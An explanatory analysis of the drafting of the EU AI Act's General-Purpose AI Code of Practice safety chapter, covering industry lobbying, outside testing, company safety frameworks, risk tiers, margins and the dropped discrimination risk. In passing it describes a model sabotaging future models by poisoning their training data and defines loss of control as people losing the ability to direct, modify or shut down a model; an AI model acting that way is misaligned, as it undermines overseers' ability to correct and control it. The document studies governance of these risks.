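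The Act's wording clearly supports the companies on some other points. Microsoft was right that reporting "near-misses" would go further than Article 55, which covers serious incidents. The article also does not require providers to publish anything. Caroli, who wanted the EU to keep its own rules, agreed with the companies about a measure in the second draft that would have made providers ensure that their business customers evaluated models as rigorously as the providers did. She thought it went beyond both the letter and the intentions of the Act.

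The argument is much weaker on security. In the joint position paper, providers asked the chairs to remove the measures on protecting stored model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and controlling access to them. They argued that intellectual property law already protected weights. But Article 55 expressly requires adequate cybersecurity for the model, and anyone who steals the weights has stolen the model. The companies could fairly object to having to store weights on dedicated devices, but that objection is about the method and doesn't put weight security outside the Act.

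Many of the disputed measures fall between these cases. A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is so broad that requiring a review every six months could be a reasonable detail or a new burden. Article 56 calls for codes that cover *at least* the duties in the Act, which suggests that a code may contain more. Signing is voluntary, so a measure that goes beyond the Act binds only the companies that accept it.

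Against that last point, the companies had a decent argument that an excessive code could become the standard for everyone. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, a provider that doesn't sign the code must still show that its own methods are equally effective.

Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, by contrast, thought the drafts were too lenient. In March they protested to Virkkunen that the third draft made it optional to assess too many risks to fundamental rights. Fortune (2025) reported that they worried the EU was weakening its rules under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration.

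### Outside testing, trade secrets and cost

The companies also argued that outside testing would not work in practice. Microsoft wrote that the science of evaluation was young, that few outside experts could assess systemic risks in models, and that there was no agreed way to judge whether their tests were valid. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google warned that outside testing could create bottlenecks and expose intellectual property.

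The joint paper was blunter, calling one proposal in the second draft "a red line". The proposal would have given outside evaluators "white-box" or "grey-box" access, meaning a full or partial view of a model's internal workings. The providers wanted to limit evaluators to an API, which lets a tester send requests to the model and see only its answers. They also wanted to stop evaluators from publishing results without the provider's consent.

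Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with AI safety groups that outside assessment should be mandatory, according to CSIS. His support is evidence against the claim that no responsible developer could accept compulsory testing, though it doesn't prove that the chairs' particular measures were workable. The shortage of qualified testers was a better objection, but it supports exceptions or a gradual start more than making all outside testing optional.

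The companies complained that disclosing details of a model's architecture and training could help competitors, and that disclosing where they store its weights could help thieves. Much of this complaint concerned the transparency chapter. The companies conceded in the joint paper that the second draft already allowed some redaction, and the final transparency chapter lets providers withhold certain information until an authority requests it and states the legal basis for the request. These worries are reasons to be careful about what a company must publish, but not to withhold a safety assessment from a regulator that can protect confidential material.

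Microsoft argued that reports every six months would take safety researchers away from their work, and it objected to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. Caroli had some sympathy. She called a suggestion that companies assign extra staff to research teams "very intrusive" and feasible at best for large companies. She was less sympathetic about elicitation, which means testing to find out what a model can do when pushed. For the most severe risks, the second draft asked companies to put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects. Caroli thought responsible companies should find that obvious.

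Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* extended the argument to carmakers, banks and chemical companies that adapt models for their own use. This was misleading about the safety chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Neither that summary nor Microsoft's April paper estimates the cost of compliance, so the warnings about innovation are hard to test.

Nemitz and Oueslati thought companies had made similar complaints before. They recalled that Google once claimed it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They also cited Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, who had blamed Europe's difficulties on fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI. They thought a clear safety standard would make AI risks insurable and customers more willing to buy. That is plausible,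 but they offered no more evidence for it than the companies did for the losses they claimed.

### Why a threat not to sign carried weight

Everyone involved knew that the Code needed the main developers' signatures. In May, the AI Office official stressed that it was important for companies to sign and said the Commission would assess their intentions. Some in civil society agreed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without signatures the Code was "going to be a joke", and that its authors therefore had to concede enough to get them. Caroli also warned that a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

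But Article 55 would still bind companies that refused to sign, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Nemitz and Oueslati added that American companies faced a risk at home, where courts might treat a failure to follow the Code as evidence of negligence. The Commission could also fall back on its own common rules, which companies could not decline.

The Commission's alternative probably became less convincing as the months passed. By June the duties were only a few weeks from applying, so starting again would have left companies without guidance and given the campaign for a pause its best argument. The companies' position also had a weakness, because each wanted the legal certainty that signing offered and could not be sure the others would hold out.

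Google's indecision may therefore have been more useful as pressure than Meta's refusal. The chairs could still hope to win Google's signature by changing the text, whereas Meta had publicly committed to rejecting the Code months before it was finished. Nemitz and Oueslati took Meta's early announcement to mean that its decision had little to do with the content. The announcement could equally have been a negotiating position, since Kaplan had rejected only the draft "as it stands today".

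### Who signed

Meta refused the final text as well. On 18 July 2025 Kaplan wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In the same statement, quoted by TipRanks, he cited the European companies that had called for a pause. He was repeating his February charge of overreach, although the chairs had cut the safety chapter considerably since then.

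Google signed with reservations. In his announcement on 30 July, Walker said he hoped the Code would give Europeans access to "secure, first-rate AI tools", and acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals. He still criticised its effect on competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

Musk's xAI also had strong reservations and signed only the safety chapter. When Kroet asked in May whether companies could sign only part of the Code, the AI Office official replied that this was not yet under discussion. The Commission's decision to allow it brought a developer of advanced models into the safety chapter, but meant dropping the idea that companies must accept the whole Code.

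Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would sign the code by the time Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* reported Meta's refusal. Microsoft and Mistral also signed, although Microsoft had criticised earlier drafts in detail. Anthropic's chief executive already supported compulsory outside assessment, the most disputed idea in the safety chapter.

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and listed xAI separately. Besides the companies above, the signatories include Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and many small firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk. Meta and Apple are absent, although Apple had been on the reported list for the provider workshops. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and now had no excuse not to uphold the Code. CCIA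 Europe still maintained that signatories were worse off than companies that stayed out, according to Agence Europe, but most of the leading developers signed.

Meta kept lobbying after its refusal. In September 2025 it asked the German economy ministry to support revising the Code and the Commission's related guidelines, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025).

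### Safety compared with copyright

Copyright seems to have provoked the stronger campaign. A nonprofit representative who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a paper for the Swedish government. The copyright rules affect every provider and the data they all train on, while the safety chapter concerns only a handful of companies. Publishers and authors were also pushing hard against industry's position on copyright. Industry reactions to the final Code were consistent with this. CCIA Europe acknowledged that the safety measures had been streamlined but complained that parts of the copyright chapter had got worse, and xAI accepted the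 safety chapter but declined the copyright chapter. Safety still mattered to the largest developers. In the joint position paper, they used the words "red line" about evaluators' access to their models, but not in the pages on copyright.

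## How company safety policies became a commitment

The companies had less reason to fight the safety chapter's first commitment, to write and follow a Framework, than to fight outside testing, because several already had a similar document. When the chairs started work in October 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a developer framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. The chairs kept the basic structure of those policies, added duties towards the regulator, and let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

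### How a developer framework works

A typical developer framework has four parts:

1. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, which describes how strong the capability must be before ordinary safeguards are no longer enough.
3. It tests its models at intervals to find out whether any of them has reached the threshold or is getting close.
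4. It commits in advance to a response, which may be stronger safeguards or, if it can't put those in place, a halt to release or even to training.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets extracts from twelve companies' policies side by side. METR is a US research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds in May 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that most attackers could not steal the model. If even temporary measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one.

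OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can agree on rules like these, because most of the burden comes only when the capability appears. The weak point is the testing, since a threshold gives no protection if the tests miss the capability or the company persuades itself that a model falls just short of the threshold.

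### From METR to the Seoul summit

METR says it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

Later that May, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the UK, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only those three had already released detailed policies. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. They were to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

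Nobody could enforce the Seoul commitments. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published safety policies. METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had made the commitments but not published a policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, among the international approaches the chairs had reviewed. It also borrows their vocabulary in requiring a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cites Outcome 3.VIII of the commitments in support of a measure on input from governments and other outsiders.

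The evidence that METR and the three companies shaped the safety chapter is less direct. The first draft's list of sources includes "existing best practices" but names no company or nonprofit. METR very likely influenced the chapter through the Seoul commitments, because sixteen companies agreed in them to do what METR had proposed and the three companies had already tried. No published document shows that METR persuaded the chairs directly.

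### How the company policies stand in late 2026

The policies available to the chairs in 2024 have since changed a great deal, Anthropic's most of all. Anthropic's version log (2026) records a second edition on 15 October 2024, a month before the first draft of the Code, and a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.3 followed in May, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

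The rewrite removed the old policy's best-known promise, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise implied that the company would pause if they didn't. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's reasons for dropping it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic paused while its competitors carried on, less careful developers might take the lead. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

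Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report on its models, published every three to six months. It now presents some of its stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause if it thinks it should.

Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not follow in practice. They also pointed out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher and treated the rewrite as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments.

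When METR compared companies' safety policies in December 2025, OpenAI's was in its second version and Google DeepMind's in its third. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that in July 2026, days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI set out how its safety and security work matches the Code. Anthropic instead wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so its obligations to the regulator are now set out there rather than in its better-known public policy.

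### The four components in the drafts and the final text

Four components of the first draft closely resemble parts of the company policies or the Seoul commitments. The chairs' final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, includes all four in Commitments 1 and 4.

| Component | Company policies with it, in METR's count of twelve | First draft | Final text |
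|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | 9 | Sub-measure 9.3 | Measure 4.1 |
| Forecasts of when a model will reach a tier | Not counted | Sub-measure 9.4 | Measure 1.1 |
| Safeguards matched to tiers | 12 have safeguards for release, 11 for model security | Measure 12 | Measure 1.1 |
| Conditions for not proceeding | 9 for release, 8 for development | Measure 14 | Measure 4.2 |

**Risk tiers.** Under the first draft, companies would have to sort dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, including at least one for intolerable risk. The chairs did not know what the tiers should be and asked participants whether a standard was emerging.

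In the second draft, the chairs tried to make the risk tiers comparable. Where possible, companies would define them on a fixed scale shared by all signatories. They would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. The third draft dropped the shared scale because, according to the chairs' note, it contradicted the freedom that the same measure gave companies to define tiers in different ways. The two were inconsistent, but the chairs could equally have resolved this by reducing the freedom.

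The third draft still required an "unacceptable" tier for each risk on the compulsory list and gave two examples. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. In the other, a model sabotaged future models by poisoning their training data. The chairs added that they did not endorse the content of the examples, which were meant to illustrate a structure.

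Under the final text, companies must define their tiers in terms of model capabilities, though they may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies no longer have to label a tier unacceptable, but they must explain how they use their tiers to decide what is acceptable and why that method works. For risks other than the four specified systemic risks, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

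The first draft of the Code called for best-effort estimates of when a model would show the warning signs that the company had identified, because a company that expects to reach a risk tier in six months needs to start building safeguards now. The second draft extended the estimates to every tier not yet reached. Participants objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. The chairs agreed and limited the forecasts in the third draft to capabilities.

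The final text narrows the duty again. For each risk with tiers, a company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range or a probability distribution and draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. A joint forecast could be better informed than a single company's, but it could also hide that one company is well ahead of the rest.

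**Safeguards matched to tiers.** The first draft required a company to map each tier to the safeguards it would need, and to say where no adequate safeguard existed yet. The third draft required as much technical detail as the science allowed, along with the conditions under which the safeguards might fail. The final text requires only "a high-level description" of each tier's safeguards in the Framework. Companies instead give the detail in the Model Report, which covers the safeguards on a particular model and their limitations. The AI Office therefore learns less about a company's plans for future models than it would have under the third draft.

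The conditions for stopping work on a model became stricter during drafting. The first draft let each company write its own conditions, and a company that had stopped could resume by presenting a cost-benefit analysis. The final Code drops that option. A signatory will proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must act before going on, if necessary by holding the model back, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it.

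This rule goes beyond what some signatories had promised on their own. METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon or xAI, and both companies have signed the safety chapter.

The chairs also dropped the idea of external authorisation. Under the first draft, companies would specify when a decision would "require authorisation from external actors", such as the AI Office. The second draft made clear that no authorisation was necessary. Under the final text, companies need only describe whether and how outsiders have input, and they can comply by stating that outsiders have none. The chairs cited the Seoul commitments for this measure, so in this case the Seoul text supported a weaker duty than the first draft had proposed.

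### Testing at every fourfold increase in compute

A company that tests a model only when it is finished may discover a dangerous capability months after the model acquired it. The first draft therefore required companies to collect evidence at regular points during training, for example at "every four-fold increase in effective compute". Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms.

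The fourfold figure matches Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's original policy used a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one, so Anthropic is the most likely source of the example. But the chairs did not say where they got it, and four is not an unusual number. In the second draft the interval became "two- to four-fold", which includes OpenAI's figure and suggests that the chairs were looking at several policies.

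The third draft kept that range but made it one option among several. A company could also test after particular stages of training, before giving more people access to the model, before connecting it to the internet, or when it reached a set score. The chairs said they wanted to allow for technical developments. At each milestone, the company had to ask whether the model might reach a tier before the next milestone without adequate safeguards.

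The final text renamed the milestones "trigger points" and dropped the number. Each company chooses its own trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the computation a model uses when answering, and must describe and justify them in the Framework. The tests at these points can be "lighter-touch", for example automated, and need not meet the Code's full standards for model evaluation. Companies must carry out the full assessment before release and again when certain changes occur.

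A rule based only on training compute would miss some of the large improvements a model can gain from later training or from more computation at the time of use. Fixed numbers also proved awkward for Anthropic. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that tests in one area had not been designed around a required sixfold "scaling buffer". The buffer was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous, but Anthropic's methods could not predict this with confidence.

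But Anthropic could report being three days late only because its policy contained a deadline. If a company describes its trigger points in general terms, neither its own staff nor the AI Office may be able to tell when it has missed one.

### What the Code adds to the company policies

Signatories must leave a safety margin when they compare a model with their criteria. The margin must allow for three uncertainties: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated what it can do, and people may get round the safeguards. Anthropic's scaling buffer was an early version of this idea. The second draft required a "considerable" margin, the third a "sufficiently wide" one, and the final text an "appropriate" one. The final text lists the uncertainties more fully but is less clear that the margin must be large.

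Each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that details its safety margins, states the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for proceeding would fail, and describes how it made the decision. Some companies already published test results with their models. Under the Code, signatories must explain their reasoning to the AI Office, which can ask questions and impose fines.

A company must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, and must do the same for each update. Updates must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. These requirements do not determine what the company discloses to the public.

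At least every twelve months after placing a model on the market, a signatory must assess whether its Framework is adequate for current and expected models, and whether it has followed the Framework. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if it might breach the Framework again. A serious incident or a major change in how it develops models can make an assessment due sooner. The first draft also included a yearly check, which the company would present to its board.

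Anthropic already has an outside party review each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The Code requires a similar yearly review for every signatory, but companies can do it themselves.

### An invented example of a release decision

A company about to release a model might worry about cyberattacks. Its Framework might have a tier for models that can break into a typical business network without human help. To make the tier measurable, the company could build 100 test networks and set the threshold at 50 successful break-ins.

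- **Test score:** the new model breaks into 38 networks, so it appears to be below the tier.
- **Margin:** the company's previous model gained nine points in the months after release, as users built better tools around it. The company adds six points for weaknesses in its own testing. With a margin of 15, any score of 35 or more counts as reaching the tier.
- **Decision:** 38 is above 35, so the company cannot proceed with the release as planned. It adds filters and limits the relevant features to vetted customers.
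- **Second round:** with the safeguards in place, skilled testers manage only three break-ins. The Framework allows up to 20 for a protected model, and three plus the margin of 15 is 18. The company decides that the risk is acceptable and explains the figures in its Model Report.

A competitor with the same model, test and tier might choose a margin of ten. Its limit would then be 40, and it could release the model with no new safeguards.

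A margin of ten points is probably too small. If the 100 networks are a random sample of the networks that matter, the standard error of a score of 38% is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or about five percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 48%. A ten-point margin would cover that chance variation but leave almost nothing for weak testing or later improvements, which the Code requires companies to consider. The AI Office could challenge the competitor on that ground, but it could not cite a number that the competitor had broken, because the Code doesn't set one.

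### Whether the Code makes company promises checkable

Supporters of the Code can argue that it turned voluntary promises into duties that a regulator can check. Anthropic's rewrite is the best evidence for this. A company can delete a promise to pause from its own policy at any time, but Measure 4.2 still applies to it while it remains a signatory. Anthropic may still weaken its Framework, but the AI Office will receive the new version and the reasons for the change within days, and can ask whether the new version is still adequate.

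The Code also covers companies that had not kept their earlier promises. Mistral AI made the Seoul commitments but, according to METR, had not published a policy. As a signatory to the Code, it must write a Framework for any model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office.

Signatories also cannot leave out a risk that the Code specifies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed nuclear and radiological risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic may have considered those risks unlikely to be catastrophic. A signatory to the safety chapter must still define risk tiers for them.

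Critics can reply that the Code mostly checks whether companies follow a standard they wrote themselves. Each company chooses the tiers, the tests for them, the size of the margin and the level of risk it will accept. The policies METR collected show how much these choices can differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If rival models already offer the same dangerous help, that help may no longer count as unique under Meta's test, but it would still count under OpenAI's. Meta has not signed the Code, but Measure 4.1 does not expressly rule out a threshold like Meta's.

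The requirement that a Framework be "state-of-the-art" offers some protection against very weak ones. But the third draft's definition took account of industry consensus as well as guidance from the AI Office. If the leading companies relax their policies together, the state of the art could become less demanding. Williams and Freund similarly warned that other developers might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

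The supporters are right that a signatory can no longer skip the assessment, keep its reasoning to itself or quietly change its policy. But the critics are also right that the text leaves the level of safety almost entirely to the company's first proposal. How much that matters depends on the AI Office. With enough expertise, it could reject poor justifications, and over time its decisions would amount to a common standard. If it accepted whatever it received, companies would be "grading [their] own homework", a phrase Williams and Freund used about Anthropic's own reports.

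### The case for thresholds set by the regulator

Some critics would go further and have the regulator decide how much risk is acceptable. Their most basic argument is that a company earns the profit from releasing a model, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a biological attack or a failure of critical infrastructure. In other dangerous industries, companies don't usually choose the acceptable level of risk. European rules for large aircraft, for instance, require catastrophic system failures to be extremely improbable, on the order of one per billion flight hours.

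Anthropic's account of its rewrite supports the critics on two further points. Anthropic conceded that when crossing a threshold is burdensome, a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed it. A company that also writes the threshold can avoid the burden by setting it higher. Anthropic also argued that caution is hard to sustain when competitors don't match it. A common threshold would reduce a cautious company's disadvantage, at least against competitors that sell in the EU. Williams and Freund similarly concluded that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

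The main objection to a legal limit on AI risk is that nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. Engineers can use tests and millions of flights to estimate how often an aircraft part fails. There is no comparable record for biological attacks that use AI, and the Code accepts estimates as rough as "moderate" or "critical". A limit of, say, one chance in a million would look precise, but companies could meet it by choosing convenient assumptions. A badly chosen limit might also be hard to change, or give companies a reason to do no more than the minimum.

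This objection is strong against a limit on the probability of harm but weaker against common capability tiers, such as a shared description of how much help with a biological weapon is too much and an agreed way to test for it. Companies already describe such capabilities in their own policies. The second draft's "fixed and comparable scale" would have been a step toward common tiers, and would have made it much easier to see when two companies were treating the same model differently.

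Law and politics also limited what the chairs could do. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, they wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", though they considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, and a voluntary code with strict limits might have attracted few signatures. California's lawmakers had more freedom but made much the same choice in Senate Bill 53, their law on advanced AI. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, but the passages METR quotes let developers choose those thresholds themselves.

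The AI Office could still narrow the companies' discretion by issuing guidance, without a new code. A recital in the final text commits signatories to interpreting the whole chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, although the second draft's explicit reference to guidance on unacceptable risk is gone. The obvious first step would be guidance on what counts as an "appropriate" tier or margin.

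## Which risks every signatory must assess

A company's risk tiers and safety margins only help with risks that the company assesses. Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, the company follows a process to decide whether its model poses a systemic risk, and it may conclude that no further action is needed.

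The first draft named six risks. The biggest dispute was over large-scale discrimination, which the chairs kept on the compulsory list for two drafts and then removed.

### From six risks to four

| First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Kept | Kept | Specified risk |
| CBRN weapons | Kept | Kept, with accidents added | Specified risk |
| Loss of control | Renamed "loss of human oversight" | Old name restored | Specified risk |
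| Automated AI research | Merged into loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Narrowed to large-scale, harmful manipulation | Narrowed to changing people's behaviour | Specified risk, widened to cover beliefs |
| Large-scale discrimination | Kept, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Moved to the optional list | An example that companies must draw on when listing possible risks |

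Automated AI research was listed as a separate risk for only five weeks. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included it because models that do AI research could speed up development so much that dangerous models appear unexpectedly. In the second draft, the chairs made it one example of loss of human oversight. The final text defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and mentions models that create or improve other models as one way this could happen. This change narrowed the risk. If AI greatly accelerates a company's research but its staff can still shut every model down, the company can argue that the definition doesn't apply.

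The definition of manipulation changed more than that of any other risk that stayed on the list. The first draft covered disinformation and misinformation, and gave election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge" as examples. By the third draft, manipulation meant distorting people's behaviour, especially over a long conversation, so that they make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. The chairs put false content and threats to democratic processes on the optional list. They partly reversed this in the final text, where manipulation covers beliefs as well as behaviour and can target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The definition still requires a "strategic" distortion, so a model that merely repeats errors to millions of people probably falls outside it.

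### The second draft's two lists

Corporate Europe Observatory traces the dispute over discrimination to the second draft, in which the chairs separated "selected systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration". This split had already begun in the first draft, which listed six risks and allowed companies to identify others, such as major accidents and large-scale invasions of privacy. The chairs had also asked participants how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

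The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put both kinds of material on the additional list, along with privacy. Companies would commit to "considering" the risks on this list, but a later clause only "invited" them to draw from it. Van der Geest of Article 19 called the list optional, which was a fair description of its effect, although the first draft had required even less.

Discrimination was still on the compulsory list. The chairs gave two examples: the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass on discriminatory patterns to the many products built on them. They excluded deliberate misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

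If discrimination had been on the compulsory list, a company would have had to define tiers of it, including one it considered unacceptable, and explain how its safeguards would keep the model below that tier. Few companies would welcome this, because it would mean stating how much illegal discrimination they could accept.

### The companies' request

Google and Microsoft responded to the second draft by asking for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the two companies had worded this request identically in their papers.

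In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs did as the companies had asked and made "risk to non-discrimination" one example in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A company would have to assess such a risk only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

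The change matches the request, but nothing published links them. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws could address them better. In the same note, they credited participants' feedback for restoring the name "loss of control" but did not mention feedback as a reason for moving discrimination.

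The chairs may have left it out. They may also have reached the same view as the companies independently, since the second draft already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" as a consideration in choosing risks. But the chairs had applied that consideration in December and still kept discrimination among the risks, and they never explained why it led to a different result in March. Company influence is therefore plausible but undocumented.

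### The protests

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) appeared on 18 March, a week after the draft. CDT argued that the draft made assessing rights risks optional and, by telling companies to select only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, discouraged them from assessing others. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had taken part in two of the three working groups on safety, also complained that the text was moving away from protecting fundamental rights.

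5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, then published *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen. Its 16 signatories included 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, CDT Europe and several individual academics. Pour Demain and The Future Society, which had concentrated on the dangers of very capable models, also signed, so nonprofits from both camps opposed the change.

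The letter's signatories worried that, with an optional list, outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company behind a model had selected. Companies that build products on the model might get no information about the other risks, yet would have to deal with them. The signatories wanted Virkkunen to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images back on the list of systemic risks. They also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign.

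The lawmakers' protest probably carried more political weight. Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members of the European Parliament who expressed "great concern" to Virkkunen. According to the joint letter, those who wrote included the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states, and Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. They argued that harm to fundamental rights already counts as significant under the Act, so the chairs had no reason to narrow the definition further.

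### Whether discrimination can be a systemic risk

The legal dispute is about the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The chairs relied on its requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, while their critics relied on its mention of fundamental rights.

On the chairs' reading, a risk qualifies only if it arises from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. A model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen would clearly qualify if no weaker model could give the same help. A model that ranks women's job applications below men's might not, because much smaller models can have the same bias. The mention of fundamental rights then describes one kind of serious harm, which must still come from advanced capabilities.

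CDT attacked this reading on several grounds:

- **The recitals.** Recital 110 specifically mentions harmful bias and discrimination, as well as harm to privacy. It also explains that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.
- **The threshold.** Recital 111 describes the thresholds for classifying models as strong predictors of systemic risk. CDT thought that a model above the threshold should therefore not face a second test for each risk.
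- **Incident reports.** The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of fundamental-rights law. It would be odd if companies had to report such harm afterwards but not look for it beforehand.
- **Standards.** Under Article 41, the Commission can replace technical standards that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT found it "perplexing" that the Code could have the same gap.

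The joint letter added that Article 51 also covers models whose *impact* is equivalent to that of the most capable ones.

The point about Article 51 is weak because that article determines which models are covered, not which of their risks are systemic. The argument from the threshold is weak for a similar reason, since a model powerful enough to pose systemic risks can also cause harms that aren't systemic. If passing the threshold made all of a model's risks systemic, the word "specific" would have almost no effect.

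Recital 110 is much better evidence, because it mentions discrimination when explaining what systemic risks are. If the chairs' reading excludes nearly all discrimination, that passage serves little purpose.

CDT also argued that discrimination can pass the narrow test. It cited research on African American English in which larger models sometimes understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a good counterexample to the assumption that bias is a defect of weak models, but it concerns one form of prejudice and doesn't show that discrimination in general gets worse as models improve.

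The chairs' reading fits the wording of the article slightly better, but it doesn't justify always excluding discrimination. Whether a bias is specific to advanced capabilities is partly a factual question about each model, which is a reason to make companies investigate it.

The Code could not settle the legal question anyway. The AI Office noted in the second draft that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign, and that the list might belong in its own guidelines. According to the third draft's preamble, gaps in the Code do not excuse providers from assessing systemic risks. If discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, Article 55 requires providers to assess it, whichever list it is on.

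### Whether other laws cover the same harm

The chairs' second reason for the change was that other laws could better address the removed risks. They named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each.

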